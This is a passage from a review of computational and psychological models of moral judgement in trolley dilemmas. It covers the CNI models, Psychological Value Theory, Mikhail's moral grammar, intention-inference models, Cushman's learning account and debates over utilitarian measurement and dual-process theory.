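For N, norms requiring people to act had more influence than norms prohibiting action, the opposite of what Baron and Goodwin expected and of what research on omission bias would suggest. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer speculated that people feel strongly about stopping someone else from doing harm. Gawronski and Ng point out that most of the dilemmas don't involve anyone else doing harm, and that those dilemmas showed the same pattern. They suspect that the option to skip changed how people answered.

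This assumption may be right, but nobody can test it in the original task, which provides too few percentages. The original model overestimates inaction bias if prohibitions are stronger than requirements to act, as in the example above, and underestimates it if requirements are stronger. Until researchers settle this, an I slightly above 0.5 is weak evidence of a general preference for inaction.

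The pattern of skipping is also a problem for the CNIS model's explanation of it. If C and N were the same in all four versions, people would skip all four equally often. But 74% of skips came from the two versions in which norms and consequences conflict. Gawronski and Ng object that the skip option therefore loses answers to the most informative dilemmas. The figure also suggests that many people skip because they respond to both norms and consequences, rather than to neither.

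Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer have since added this possibility in a *Conflict model*, which has a separate path for people who feel torn between the utilitarian and deontological answers. They tested its measure of conflict in a preregistered experiment. A further study compared ways of answering, and its results favoured letting people opt out when they feel conflicted. Participants felt more conflict in some versions than in others, which is another problem for the original model. A forced choice hides how many people found the killing neither clearly acceptable nor clearly wrong.

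People who seem to prefer inaction may just prefer to leave things as they are. The two preferences differ when an action already under way will cause harm unless the agent cancels it. A variant called the *proCNI model* measures the second preference, called inertia, by varying whether acting or not acting is the default. But all its dilemmas involve prohibitions, so its $N$ has the same defect as $D$ in process dissociation.

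### A rival without a constraint

All these models include some quantity for norms, but Psychological Value Theory, which Cohen and Ahn proposed in 2016, does not. According to the theory, people facing a moral dilemma try to save whichever side they value more, just as they would choose between any other two options, and they sometimes make mistakes.

The researchers measure these values separately from any dilemma. They tell participants that a chimpanzee has a personal value of 1,000 and ask them to rate other people, animals and objects in proportion, so that something twice as valuable gets 2,000. Many people each give one estimate of the value of, say, an astronaut. The researchers use the spread of these estimates to represent how one person's sense of the astronaut's value varies from moment to moment.

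To predict a choice between an astronaut and a thief, the model draws a random value from each spread and takes one step towards saving whoever got the higher value. It repeats this until it reaches a boundary that represents a decision, a process psychologists call *evidence accumulation*. The decision is quick and consistent when the two spreads hardly overlap, because almost every step goes the same way. With a lot of overlap, the steps change direction often, so the decision takes longer and more often favours the person whose values are usually lower.

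*Why moral judgments change across variations of trolley-like problems* (Cohen and Quinlan, 2025) reports experiments in which participants chose between acting and doing nothing, and the people on each side varied from one dilemma to the next. The model explained about 90% of the variation in choices and response times, and the overlap in values predicted both far better than the number of lives saved did. If researchers fit a penalty while giving every life equal value, an apparent reluctance to kill could therefore be partly a high opinion of the person on the side track.

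The values alone don't explain why people who would turn the trolley refuse to push the man, because the same people are at stake in both cases. Cohen and Quinlan consider two biases that could explain the difference. They compare the decision to a foot race between the bystander and the people in danger, in which the loser dies. A *starting bias* gives every bystander a head start, while an *evaluation bias* gives every bystander better shoes, which add a constant amount to their speed.

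A simplified random walk with invented numbers illustrates the effects. Suppose ten steps separate "do nothing" from "do something". An unbiased walk starts in the middle. A walk with a starting bias starts three steps from "do nothing". A walk with an evaluation bias starts in the middle, but a step that would otherwise have a 50% chance of going towards "do nothing" has a 54% chance.

| Chance that an unbiased step favours acting | Share who act, no bias | Share who act, starting bias | Share who act, evaluation bias |
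|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 60% | 88% | 72% | 76% |
| 70% | 99% | 92% | 97% |

Distinguishing the two biases by choices alone would take a large sample. Response times separate them more clearly. In the first row, the walk with a starting bias takes an average of 17 steps to reach "do nothing" and 30 to reach "do something", because it starts much closer to the "do nothing" boundary. With the evaluation bias, both decisions take about 24 steps on average.

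Cohen and Quinlan (2025) applied the theory to variations of the switch and footbridge dilemmas in three experiments, predicting both what people would choose and how quickly they would answer. They found that a response bias could explain why choices changed between variations. On this account, people value the victims the same way in every variation, but their bias towards doing nothing varies in strength.

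### Whether the bias explains the resistance

Cohen and Quinlan's Psychological Value Theory has an advantage over many accounts of moral judgement because its predictions could easily have been wrong. It predicts particular percentages and response times from values that the researchers measured beforehand. A theory that predicts only that one response will be slower than another is harder to refute, because many more results would agree with it.

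But the values don't determine the size of the bias. If researchers estimate the bias from the same answers it is supposed to explain, saying that it is larger for the footbridge only restates that fewer people push. Quinlan and Cohen suggest that a change in bias could also explain why fewer students refused to shock a mouse when the cages were real, and that cultural norms can shift the bias. These explanations are possible, but a bias that can change with the story, the culture and the setting will fit most differences between percentages unless response times or some independent measurement constrain it.

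The evaluation bias in the table predicts the same choices as a constraint would. Subtracting a fixed intervention penalty of 0.85 from the value of acting, as in the models fitted to the Moral Machine data, gives exactly the percentages in the last column. A dataset of choices can't show whether that penalty is a bias or a moral reason.

A starting bias is more distinctive, because it exists before any comparison of the people at stake. (*How peer influence shapes value computation in moral decision-making* uses the term in the same way, in a similar model of choices involving money and pain.) Evidence of a starting bias would count against the idea that people weigh the wrongness of pushing along with the lives, but it would not rule out a constraint. Someone who believed that pushing people to their deaths is wrong could lean towards refusing as soon as she read the word "push", before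 thinking about who would die, and still give way if the benefit were large enough.

Quinlan and Cohen suggest that the bias reflects how bad different mistakes would be, and that people lean towards inaction on the footbridge to avoid killing the wrong person. This explains the bias only if killing the wrong person is a worse mistake than letting the wrong people die. On a plain utilitarian view, how bad a mistake is depends on how much value is lost, not on whether the agent caused the loss by acting. Anyone who treats killing the wrong person as the worse mistake for some other reason accepts something very like the distinction between killing and letting die. The constraint is then still part of the theory, but it applies to the weighing of mistakes instead of the values of the options.

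The theory would explain more if researchers could predict the bias from something besides people's answers to sacrificial dilemmas. They could measure whether the same people lean towards inaction in choices where nobody gets hurt, or vary the penalty for each kind of mistake and see whether the bias changes with it. The reversed footbridge case would be another good test, because people biased towards inaction should tend to let the man fall.

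The Polish data suggest that both a moral norm and a reluctance to act contribute to the refusal to push. People with a higher I were less willing to push, which a bias towards inaction could explain. But people with a higher N were also less willing to push, and a bias towards inaction could not explain this, because they are readier to carry out a rescue.

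## Modelling whether the death is intended

People resist pushing the man more than turning the trolley, and neither a bias towards inaction nor an intervention penalty can by itself explain the difference. In both cases the agent acts once and one person dies instead of five, so a model with a single bias or penalty predicts the same answer to both. Some researchers have instead tried to derive the difference from the agent's plan, on the theory that people object more to harm used as a means than to harm that is a side effect.

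### Mikhail's moral grammar

The legal scholar John Mikhail compares moral judgement to grammar. Speakers can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical even when they can't state the rule it breaks, and Mikhail thinks people recognise wrongful killings in a similar way. Mikhail (2017) describes moral judgement as computational, unconscious and innate.

A trolley story mostly describes tracks, switches and bodies, and rarely mentions what the agent intends. Mikhail (2011), in *Moral Grammar and Intuitive Jurisprudence*, sets out a formal model of how a reader gets from such a story to a verdict. Roughly, the reader does five things:

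1. Puts the events in order of time.
2. Works out which events cause which.
3. Marks deaths as bad effects and the prevention of deaths as good ones.
4. Presumes that the agent is aiming at the good effects, unless the story suggests otherwise.
5. Classifies what the agent does under legal headings such as battery and homicide.

Battery is, roughly, harmful contact with someone who has not consented to it. The agent needn't touch the victim directly, so sending a trolley into a man counts as battery.

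The result is a tree, in a format that Mikhail adapted from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. The trunk runs from the agent's bodily movement up to the goal, and everything on the way is a means. Side effects branch off. In words, the two trees look like this:

- **Switch, trunk:** the agent throws the switch → the trolley turns → the five are safe (goal).
- **Switch, branch from the turning of the trolley:** the trolley hits the man on the side track (battery) → he dies (homicide).
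- **Footbridge, trunk:** the agent pushes the man (battery) → the trolley hits him (battery) → the trolley stops → the five are safe (goal).
- **Footbridge, branch from the collision:** he dies (homicide).

The reader then applies rules that normally forbid battery and homicide, but the doctrine of double effect makes an exception. Following Mikhail, *Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence* (Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) lists four conditions for this exception: the act is not wrong in itself, the agent intends the good outcomes and not the bad ones, the good cannot be achieved without the bad, and the bad is not out of proportion to the good. Throwing the switch meets all four. Pushing the man fails the first condition, because the push is itself a battery, and the second, because the agent intends the trolley to hit him.

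The man's death is not on the trunk of either tree. The agent on the footbridge needs the trolley to hit the man, but would be glad if he survived. A rule against intending death would therefore permit the push, which is the loophole Foot's potholers tried to use. Mikhail closes it much as Quinn did, by looking at what the agent intends to do to the victim, so his rule is about intended battery.

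The model needs no separate weight for the footbridge, because the same rules give different verdicts when the trees differ. But each verdict is either permissible or impermissible, while respondents are divided. On the looping track, the collision is on the trunk, so turning the trolley is an intentional battery and the exception doesn't apply, but 56% of people in Hauser and colleagues' data called it permissible.

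Step 4 is also only a presumption. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) give the example of someone who raises her hand and hits a person getting up from a chair. People may blame her more if she meant to hit him than if she only wanted to answer a question, though the movement is the same. A fuller model would have to estimate how likely each motive is from what the agent does.

### A counterfactual test for intention

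Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015) built such a model in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*. It represents a dilemma as an *influence diagram*, a chart of causes and effects with three kinds of node. Decision nodes are choices, such as whether to throw the switch. State nodes are facts that depend on the choice, such as whether the trolley hits the man. Utility nodes represent how much the agent cares about the results.

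A *policy* σ is a choice at every decision node. The value of a policy is the average utility of its possible outcomes ζ, weighted by their probabilities, and a rational agent picks the policy σ\* with the highest value:

$$\sigma^* = \arg\max_{\sigma} \sum_{\zeta} P(\zeta \mid \sigma)\,U(\zeta)$$

The model then picks out the best outcome the agent can foresee under this policy, $F = \arg\max_{\zeta} U(\zeta)P(\zeta \mid \sigma^*)$. In a trolley case with no uncertainty, this is what will happen.

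The agent intends only part of *F*. To find that part, the modeller removes part of the outcome from the diagram and works out the best policy again. If the best policy changes, the agent was acting for the sake of what was removed. The intended outcomes are the smallest set of nodes whose removal changes the policy.

Suppose the agent values each life at 1, and taking any action subtracts 0.05, a figure from Kleiman-Weiner's thesis. Throwing the switch is then worth 5 − 1 − 0.05 = 3.95 more than doing nothing. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues apply the test to the switch and the loop. They don't include the footbridge, but its diagram is easy to draw the same way.

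| Case | What the modeller removes | Value of acting afterwards | Does the agent still act? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | The rescue of the five | −1.05 | No | Intended |
| Switch | The collision with the man and his death | 4.95 | Yes | Side effect |
| Loop | The collision, so that the trolley runs on into the five | −0.05 | No | Intended |
| Loop | The man's death, though the trolley still hits him | 4.95 | Yes | Side effect |
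| Footbridge | The collision, so that the trolley runs on into the five | −0.05 | No | Intended |
| Footbridge | The man's death, though the trolley still hits him | 4.95 | Yes | Side effect |

This agrees with Mikhail's trees, including the awkward part: nobody intends the death in any of the three cases.

The table treats the five people as a single node. If each had a separate node, removing one would leave a net gain of three lives, and the agent would still act. On a naive version of the test, the agent would therefore not intend to save anyone in particular. Kleiman-Weiner deals with this by using Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of causation, which also removes nodes in combination. Removing four of the five leaves a value of −0.05, so the agent would no longer act. Each of the five belongs to such a group of four, so the agent counts as intending to save each of them.

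The test has to cover whole plans, as the "side-side track" case shows. A trolley is heading for one person. One switch would send it towards five people, but a second switch further on could then divert it onto an empty track. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues think throwing the first switch is permissible if the person doing it intends to throw the second too. A model that scored each action separately would score the first as killing five people to save one.

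### Inferring what the agent wanted

Observers usually don't know what an agent wants, so the model has to infer it. It starts with a guess about how common various desires *D* and norms *N* are, works out what intention *I* each combination would produce, and updates the guess after observing the action *A*:

$$P(I, D, N \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid I)\,P(I \mid D, N)\,P(D, N)}{P(A)}$$

A computer simulates many agents with random desires, computes what each would choose, and discards those whose choice differs from the one observed. The share of the remaining agents with a given motive estimates how likely that motive is.

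One version of the model assumes that 15% of agents want as many deaths as possible, and that 55% follow a norm on which a brother counts for as much as 30 strangers. Ignoring the model's random noise, only the murderous agents would turn the trolley away from one stranger and kill five, so the inferred probability of an intention to kill is 100%. If the one person is the agent's brother, well-meaning agents who put loved ones first would also turn the trolley, and they make up 0.85 × 0.55, or about 47%, of the population. The probability of an intention to kill then falls to about 13%, because saving the brother is a more likely explanation of the choice.

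To get a judgement of permissibility, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues combine two scores. One falls as an intention to harm becomes more likely, and the other rises with the number of lives saved minus the number lost:

$$\text{per}_{\text{int}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-7(1-P(\text{harm})-0.7)}} \qquad \text{per}_{\text{lives}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.3\,\Delta\text{lives}}}$$

$$\text{per} = 0.8\,\text{per}_{\text{int}} + 0.2\,\text{per}_{\text{lives}}$$

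In a test of the model, 100 online participants read stories in which Hank threw the switch. Each story used the ordinary switch layout, with one, two or five strangers or Hank's brother on each track, in one of 11 arrangements. Participants said whether throwing the switch was permissible, whether Hank did it in order to kill the people on the side track, whether he did it to save the others, and whether he probably thought all lives should count equally. The model's predictions correlated at 0.97 with the average answers. A version with three adjustable quantities instead of five reached 0.95.

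Kleiman-Weiner's thesis extended this to 58 dilemmas in three studies, with 202, 198 and 245 participants. One study used the side-side track and varied the chance that the further switch was broken. In another, Hank owned the railway, and equipment worth over $20 million was on one of the tracks. When he killed five people to save one person and the equipment, participants inferred that he wanted to save the equipment, not that he wanted to kill the five or cared much about the one. When he had both a respectable reason and a selfish one, they tended to credit him with the respectable one, much as Mikhail's presumption of good intentions would suggest.

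In the thesis, Kleiman-Weiner also compared the intention model with a simpler one that gave a weight to each feature of the story, such as the number of people on each track and the presence of the brother. Kleiman-Weiner fitted both models to a random half of the data and tested them on the other half, 100 times. The intention model's predictions correlated at 0.94 with the answers in the test half and the feature model's at 0.71, although the intention model had four adjustable weights and the feature model had 96.

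The feature model needed separate weights for every question, whereas the intention model did well by deriving all the answers from a single inference about what Hank wanted. The comparison therefore supports the idea that people's judgements about motives, norms and permissibility are connected. It isn't evidence that people object to using someone as a means, because in all 58 dilemmas the people who die are in the way and contribute nothing to the rescue.

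### What the formula predicts for the loop and the footbridge

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compared the loop with the switch only qualitatively. They noted that people find turning the trolley onto the loop less permissible, and suggested that an intention to harm could explain this. Their formula can also be used to calculate how large the difference should be.

The answer depends on whether intending a trolley to hit someone counts as intending harm. The test classifies the collision as intended and the death as a side effect, but the modeller has to decide which of them to call "harm". The table gives the formula's predictions for each choice, assuming an observer who is sure that the agent wants to save the five and doesn't want to hurt anyone.

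| Case | Prediction if only intended death is harm | Prediction if an intended collision is harm | Share calling it permissible, in Hauser and colleagues' data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 87% | 87% | 85% |
| Loop | 87% | 16% | 56% |
| Footbridge | 87% | 16% | 12% |

If only an intended death counts as intended harm, the model can't explain any of the resistance. If an intended collision also counts, the model predicts the switch and the footbridge well, even though it wasn't fitted to these data, but it predicts the loop badly. To get 56% for the loop, the probability of an intention to harm would have to be about 0.3, but the plan on the loop can't work without the collision, so there is no reason to doubt that the collision is intended. Reducing the weight on intention could correct the prediction for the loop, but it would make the prediction for the footbridge wrong, because the test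 treats the two cases alike.

Mikhail's trees differ a little more, since the footbridge has two batteries on its trunk and the loop has one. A model that counted batteries could put the loop in between. But this amounts to adding a penalty for the push, which the experiments on personal force would support anyway.

The formula also has a ban hidden in it. When an intention to harm is certain, the score for intention is close to zero, and the score for lives can contribute at most 0.2. So the predicted permissibility of pushing the man never rises above about 21%, even if it would save a million people. The version in the thesis is stricter still. After some rearranging, it becomes

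$$\text{per} = \frac{P(\text{help})\,(1-P(\text{harm}))}{1+g}$$

where *g* is how much worse the result is than the best the agent could have achieved. If the agent certainly intends harm, this is zero whatever the numbers. Kleiman-Weiner had no data on large rescues that use someone as a means, so this is an assumption about thresholds and not a finding. A modeller who wants to leave the question open should let the weight on intention compete with the number of lives, as an ordinary penalty does.

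### A learned aversion to pushing

Cushman (2013), in *Action, Outcome, and Value*, proposed that the resistance comes from experience. The theory uses a distinction from research on learning. A *model-based* learner has a map of what leads to what, and chooses an action by working out its consequences. A *model-free* learner has no map. It stores a value *Q* for each action in each kind of situation and adjusts it whenever the reward *r* is a surprise:

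$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q_{\text{old}} + \eta\,(r - Q_{\text{old}})$$

If an action has a stored value of 1.3 and brings a reward of 2.0, the learner might raise the value to 1.5. It never stores the reason for the reward. Experimenters can see this in rats that have learned to press a lever for food. Under some conditions, a rat that has just eaten its fill will still press the lever, though it no longer wants the food.

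Most people have learned, from playgrounds or films, that pushing someone tends to lead to distress or punishment. On Cushman's account, pushing therefore has a negative stored value, while throwing a switch has hardly any. The model-based system favours saving the five in both cases, but the model-free system weighs against it only in the footbridge case. The theory also covers omissions, because stored values attach mainly to available actions rather than to doing nothing.

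Physical actions alone can't explain people's choices, since people distinguish the man on the loop from the man in front of a heavy object, even though the agent throws a switch in both cases. Cushman proposes that choosing a subgoal is also a kind of action, with its own stored value. Someone who plans to use the man must adopt the subgoal "harm a person", which has usually turned out badly, while someone who only diverts the trolley adopts the subgoal "divert a train", which has not.

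With this addition, Cushman's theory becomes hard to distinguish from Mikhail's. Both require people to represent the harm as a step in the plan towards the goal. Mikhail thinks that step matters because it breaks an innate rule, while Cushman thinks it matters because similar acts have led to bad outcomes in the past. Several observations could help decide between them.

**Unfamiliar ways of pushing.** Cushman predicts that pushing a man with one's hands will seem worse than pushing him with one's buttocks, which is a less typical way to hurt people. An account based only on intention predicts no difference. Ayars (2016), in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, doubts that the buttocks example is a fair test because it is funny, and instead cites a case from Greene and colleagues in which the man is pushed with a long pole. Few people have shoved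 anyone this way, yet respondents accepted it about as rarely as a push with bare hands. This is inconclusive evidence against Cushman, since the stored value might belong to pushing in general.

Four fifths of respondents accepted the case in which a runner knocks a man off the footbridge on the way to a switch. They should have objected if their aversion were simply to knocking people over. An account based on intention predicts their acceptance, because the runner's plan doesn't need the force. Cushman would have to explain why physical force's history of bad outcomes matters so little when the harm is a side effect.

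The theory predicts that people whose pushing led to worse consequences will condemn the footbridge sacrifice more. Ayars could find no direct test of this, and argues instead from groups whose histories probably differ. Boys use and watch more violence than girls, for example, but in a study of 8,778 people, men were slightly more willing than women to accept footbridge-style sacrifices. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the theory's prediction depends on how badly pushing has turned out, and boys may have got away with more of it. Ayars also relies on the claim that answers to the footbridge case differ little or not at all between cultures, which the later 42-country data contradict. A better test would follow children over time, or measure what happened when each participant pushed people.

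**Harmless actions.** In one experiment, participants fired fake guns at the experimenter and smacked a baby doll on a table. Their blood vessels constricted, a sign of aversion, though they knew nobody would get hurt. They reacted less when they watched somebody else do the same things. An intention to harm can't explain the aversion, since they had none. But Ayars replies that they presumably didn't think smacking a doll was wrong. Similarly, someone who has witnessed an armed robbery in a café may dread cafés without condemning people who go to them. So a learned aversion doesn't seem to be enough for a moral judgement. Ayars suggests that people may also have to recognise that the act breaks a rule.

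Cushman's best evidence on that point is that people who say they would be upset by stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife are also less willing to accept sacrifices in trolley cases, even when they answer the two questionnaires two years apart. Being upset by the sight of real injuries predicts this unwillingness weakly or not at all. Ayars notes that a third factor could produce the correlation, since people who are strict about rules against harm might dislike both pretending to stab an actor and pushing a stranger.

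More recent experiments study the learning itself. Lockwood, Klein-Flugge and colleagues (2020) found that people prioritise model-free decision making when learning to avoid harming others, which makes it more plausible that such learning contributes to moral behaviour. *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning* adapts a standard laboratory task to a trolley-type dilemma. In that task, each choice usually leads to one situation but occasionally to another. If the less common situation brings a reward, a model-free learner repeats the choice, while a model-based learner recognises that the same choice will usually lead to the other situation. The dilemma is between weighing good and bad consequences and following a moral rule, so researchers can use this design to study how people come to trust one strategy over the other, but not to find out whether their dislike of pushing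 someone began in childhood.

### Adding intention to a model of choices

Awad, Levine and colleagues, in *Computational ethics* (2022), criticize many theories of moral decision-making for being verbal and predicting only that people will choose something more often in one case than in another. For example, the verbal claim that people object to intended harm fits the looping track, but writing it as a formula showed that the predicted objection was far too strong.

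Respondents read a paragraph, but the computer is given a finished diagram, so the modeller still has to decide which events get a node, which arrows connect them and what counts as harm. In simple cases, the diagram may do no more than a yes-or-no variable recording whether the plan needs the victim. It is worth building when the plan has several steps, the outcomes are uncertain or the agent's motives are in doubt.

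The intention models also predict how people judge somebody else's act. A person making her own choice doesn't need to infer her own motives, so a model of choices can leave out the inference and keep the counterfactual test:

$$D = u(n-k) - \lambda - \mu m - \rho f$$

*D* is again the value of acting minus the value of doing nothing, *n* is the number of people saved, *k* is the number killed, and λ is the intervention penalty. The feature *m* is 1 if, by the test, the agent intends someone to be hit, and *f* is 1 if the agent pushes the victim into danger. Cushman's theory fits the same equation, with ρ representing the bad history of pushing and μ the bad history of the subgoal.

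The 42-country averages of 81% for the switch, 72% for the loop and 51% for the footbridge correspond to values of *D* of 1.45, 0.94 and 0.04. That makes μ about 0.5 and ρ about 0.9, so intention accounts for 36% of the difference between the switch and the footbridge. The difference is much larger in Hauser and colleagues' data, but intention accounts for nearly the same share of it (40%).

Both figures are probably too high, because the loop differs from the ordinary switch in its layout as well as in what the agent intends. Hauser and colleagues' matched pair keeps the layout the same and varies whether a man or a heavy object stops the trolley. Acceptance was 56% with the man and 72% with the object, which gives a μ of 0.7 on the same scale, or only 19% of the gap between the switch and the footbridge. Modellers should estimate μ from matched pairs like this one, and include trapdoor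 cases so that ρ doesn't combine the effect of pushing someone with the effect of putting him in the trolley's path.

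## What a fitted constraint shows about ethics

A model can fit people's choices very well, and estimate how much lives, intervening, intention and force count in their answers, without supporting the conclusions about morality that readers draw from it. Some readers conclude that the respondents think like utilitarians. Others conclude that the resistance to killing is an emotional mistake, that it must be right because so many people share it, or that machines should follow it.

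### Whether sacrificing one person shows concern for the greater good

Agrawal and colleagues called the part of their formula that adds up lives "Utilitarian". The weights in it only summarise a respondent's choices, so large weights on lives don't show that she is trying to do the most good, despite the name. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, point out that a fitted utility measures what a person prefers, whereas classical utilitarians use "utility" for something good in itself, such as happiness. If a respondent saves doctors because she looks down on homeless people, the formula adds up weights that reflect her prejudice as though they measured welfare.

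In *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015) looked at what else people who accept sacrifices approve of, to find out whether such people are concerned for the greater good. They ran four online studies of American adults, using the footbridge and similar cases.

| What the researchers compared with accepting sacrifices | Participants | Correlation |
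|---|---|---|
| Excusing dishonesty at work, such as padding an expense account | 194 | 0.25 |
| Giving away part of an imaginary $100 bonus | 283 | −0.12 |
| Believing that rich people should help the distant poor and protect future generations | 190 | About 0 |
| Thinking it wrong to put oneself, one's family or one's country before a greater good | 232 | About 0 |
| Giving away part of a real $1 bonus | 232 | No reliable link |

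The real donation was a poor test, because 41% of participants gave nothing and the amount given didn't correlate with the explicitly utilitarian judgements either. The correlations that did appear are small. It matters more that none of the studies found the positive relationship we would expect if people accepted sacrifices out of a general concern for everyone's welfare.

Callousness may explain some of the acceptance. Bartels and Pizarro (2011), in *The Mismeasure of Morals*, gave 208 students 14 sacrificial dilemmas and a set of personality questionnaires. Willingness to sacrifice correlated at 0.38 with psychopathic traits and at 0.35 with Machiavellianism, a cynical and manipulative attitude to other people. Kahane and colleagues also found a link with psychopathic traits in most of their studies. They found no link between willingness to sacrifice and concern for the greater good,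 even after controlling for these traits, so the presence of callous participants doesn't explain why that link was missing.

Conway, Goldstein-Greenwood and colleagues (2018), in *Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good*, replied that they call a judgement utilitarian because it favours the greater good, whatever the person's motives. They also reanalysed the psychopathy link using process dissociation, which estimates concern for outcomes (*U*) and objection to harm (*D*) separately. Antisocial traits predicted a lower *D* but not a higher *U*.

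This could mislead a modeller. Suppose a typical person has a *U* of 0.4 and a *D* of 0.67, while a callous person has a *U* of 0.3 and a *D* of 0.4. The typical person accepts 60% of harmful acts that do the most good and 20% of those that don't. The callous person accepts 72% and 42%. A modeller who used only trolley-like dilemmas would see only the 60% and the 72%, and would conclude that the callous person was more utilitarian, although she cares less about outcomes.

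Conway and colleagues also found evidence that some ordinary people accept sacrifices out of a moral concern to minimise harm. This is good evidence against the view that people accept the push only out of callousness. It doesn't show that their concern is impartial, since a person can want fewer deaths in an emergency and feel no obligation to distant strangers. Conway and colleagues' definition of "utilitarian" allows for this, but a reader who sees the word in a formula will probably overlook the possibility.

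In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) therefore measured willingness to harm and impartial concern separately, with a questionnaire called the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. *Moral responses to the COVID-19 crisis* quotes one item about torturing an innocent person to find a bomb that would kill hundreds, and another about sacrificing one's own leg to save a stranger's life. In the general population, the two attitudes were independent. People with more empathy scored higher on impartial concern and lower on willingness to harm.

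Among moral philosophers, however, the two attitudes were closely associated, presumably because a philosopher who accepts utilitarianism accepts both of its implications. Philosophers who call themselves consequentialists are also more likely than others to endorse sacrifices, but a layperson who endorses one isn't necessarily a consequentialist. Conway and Kahane, in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, disagree about how much trolley research is worth but agree that most people don't apply anything like an ethical theory. Conway et al. (2024) caution in *Is it fair to kill one to save five* that the more sophisticated measures, *U* and *D*, also describe patterns of answers rather than philosophical commitments.

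A modeller would do better to call the term "lives saved" and then test how closely it resembles utilitarianism. A utilitarian should give every life the same weight. *Sidetracked by trolleys* cites evidence that ordinary people's willingness to sacrifice someone changes when the victims are relatives or compatriots, or when the sacrifice also benefits the person deciding.

### Whether the resistance is an emotional reaction

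According to Greene's *dual-process theory*, an automatic emotional response makes people reject acts like the push, while slower, conscious reasoning about harms and benefits makes them accept acts that save more lives. The theory grew out of a brain-imaging study, published in 2001, in which Greene and colleagues scanned people as they answered "personal" dilemmas like the footbridge and "impersonal" ones like the switch.

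According to Quinlan and Cohen, personal dilemmas produced more activity in brain areas that researchers then associated with emotion, and impersonal dilemmas produced more in areas associated with working memory. People who called a personal harm appropriate also took longer to answer. Greene's team thought these people needed the extra time to overcome their emotional response.

The scans compared kinds of dilemma, so they didn't show that people who would push were using different parts of the brain from people who refused. A 2004 study did compare answers. When people accepted a personal harm, an area associated with abstract reasoning was more active, as the theory predicts, but so was an area associated with emotion. Inferring a mental process from the location of brain activity is also risky, because one area can have several functions. For example, more recent research suggests that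 activity in the supposedly emotional network depends on how much detail people are holding in mind.

Evidence from brain damage is more direct. Six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which had blunted their emotions, accepted more of the difficult personal sacrifices than healthy people did. Emotion therefore probably contributes to some refusals. But this doesn't show that refusals are generally fast and unreflective, or that acceptances require slow reasoning, and Quinlan and Cohen's review found little support for either idea:

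- **Response times:** Jonathan McGuire and colleagues found that a few dilemmas in which almost nobody accepted the harm had produced the slow "appropriate" answers in the 2001 study. When they removed these dilemmas, the predicted pattern disappeared.
- **First thoughts:** Bence Bago and Wim De Neys asked people for an immediate answer and then a considered one. In about 74% of cases people accepted the sacrifice both times, and in 11% they first refused and then accepted. So about seven in eight of the considered acceptances had also been the person's first answer.
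- **Distraction and time pressure:** a 2008 experiment by Greene and colleagues found that a second task slowed down acceptances but did not make them rarer. A later study with more than 1,400 participants found that neither distraction nor time pressure changed how many people accepted the sacrifice.

*Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures* (Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues, 2020) links reasoning to accepting sacrifices. But thinking harder doesn't always lead to acceptance, since the experiments by Ng and colleagues found that thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms. Kahane adds that it takes little effort to work out that five is more than one. If the effort goes into overriding a strong reaction, it doesn't show whether the person was right to override it, since someone might need a similar effort to walk away from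 a train wreck without helping.

### The debunking argument

Suppose that Greene is right about the psychology. He and the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer think this is a reason to distrust the judgement that pushing is wrong. Dale and Gawronski (2022), in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*, set out an early version of the argument, which they take from the philosopher Selim Berker:

1. The emotional processes behind deontological intuitions respond to the features that make a dilemma personal.
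2. Those features are morally irrelevant.
3. So the processes respond to morally irrelevant features.
4. So deontological intuitions have no genuine normative force.

Singer's version appeals to evolution. He argues that our ancestors could kill one another at close quarters but could not kill at a distance by flipping a switch, so we inherited a strong aversion only to killing at close quarters. He thinks it makes no moral difference whether a method of killing is old or new.

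Berker replied in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) that the argument depends on the second premise, which brain scans can't support. That premise is a moral judgement, which Greene has to reach by armchair reflection like any other philosopher. Anyone who accepts it doesn't need to know which part of the brain was active to criticise people for treating the footbridge and the switch differently. Appealing to evolution doesn't help utilitarians either, because their intuitions also have an evolutionary history.

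Greene's later experiments also challenge the first premise. Most respondents thought it acceptable for the runner to knock a man off the footbridge, although this is about as personal as a killing can be. Force mattered mainly when the plan depended on using the victim's body. Deontologists and utilitarians disagree about whether that dependence matters morally, so a debunker can't assume that it doesn't.

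The debunker could make the weaker claim that muscular force is morally irrelevant, which most deontologists would accept. But this would explain away only part of the resistance, since about two fifths of respondents still refused when a trapdoor replaced the push.

Dale and Gawronski find two further gaps in the argument. First, deontological intuitions also include judgements about keeping promises and not shoplifting, and evidence about pushing doesn't show that these are unreliable. Second, even if force is irrelevant, it doesn't follow that people should push, because they could also become consistent by leaving the switch alone, as Thomson eventually recommended on other grounds. Greene himself asked whether people are too sensitive to force on the footbridge or not sensitive enough at the switch. The argument therefore shows at most that people misjudge one of the two cases.

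Greene argued more generally that automatic responses work well when evolution, culture or personal experience has prepared us for a situation. He thought they are less trustworthy for unfamiliar problems, such as runaway trolleys and climate change, where we should rely on conscious reasoning. Since he attributed deontological judgements to the automatic system and utilitarian ones to conscious reasoning, he concluded that we should trust the utilitarian ones more when a problem is unfamiliar.

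Dale and Gawronski use results from the CNI model to challenge the claims that concern for consequences depends on conscious reasoning and that following norms depends on emotion. If the first claim were true, distracting people should reduce their sensitivity to consequences (C). In two studies, distraction did make people less willing to kill for a large benefit, but only because their general preference for inaction (I) rose, while C didn't fall. If the second claim were true, a more personal question should increase sensitivity to norms (N), but asking people what they would do, instead of what is acceptable, reduced it.

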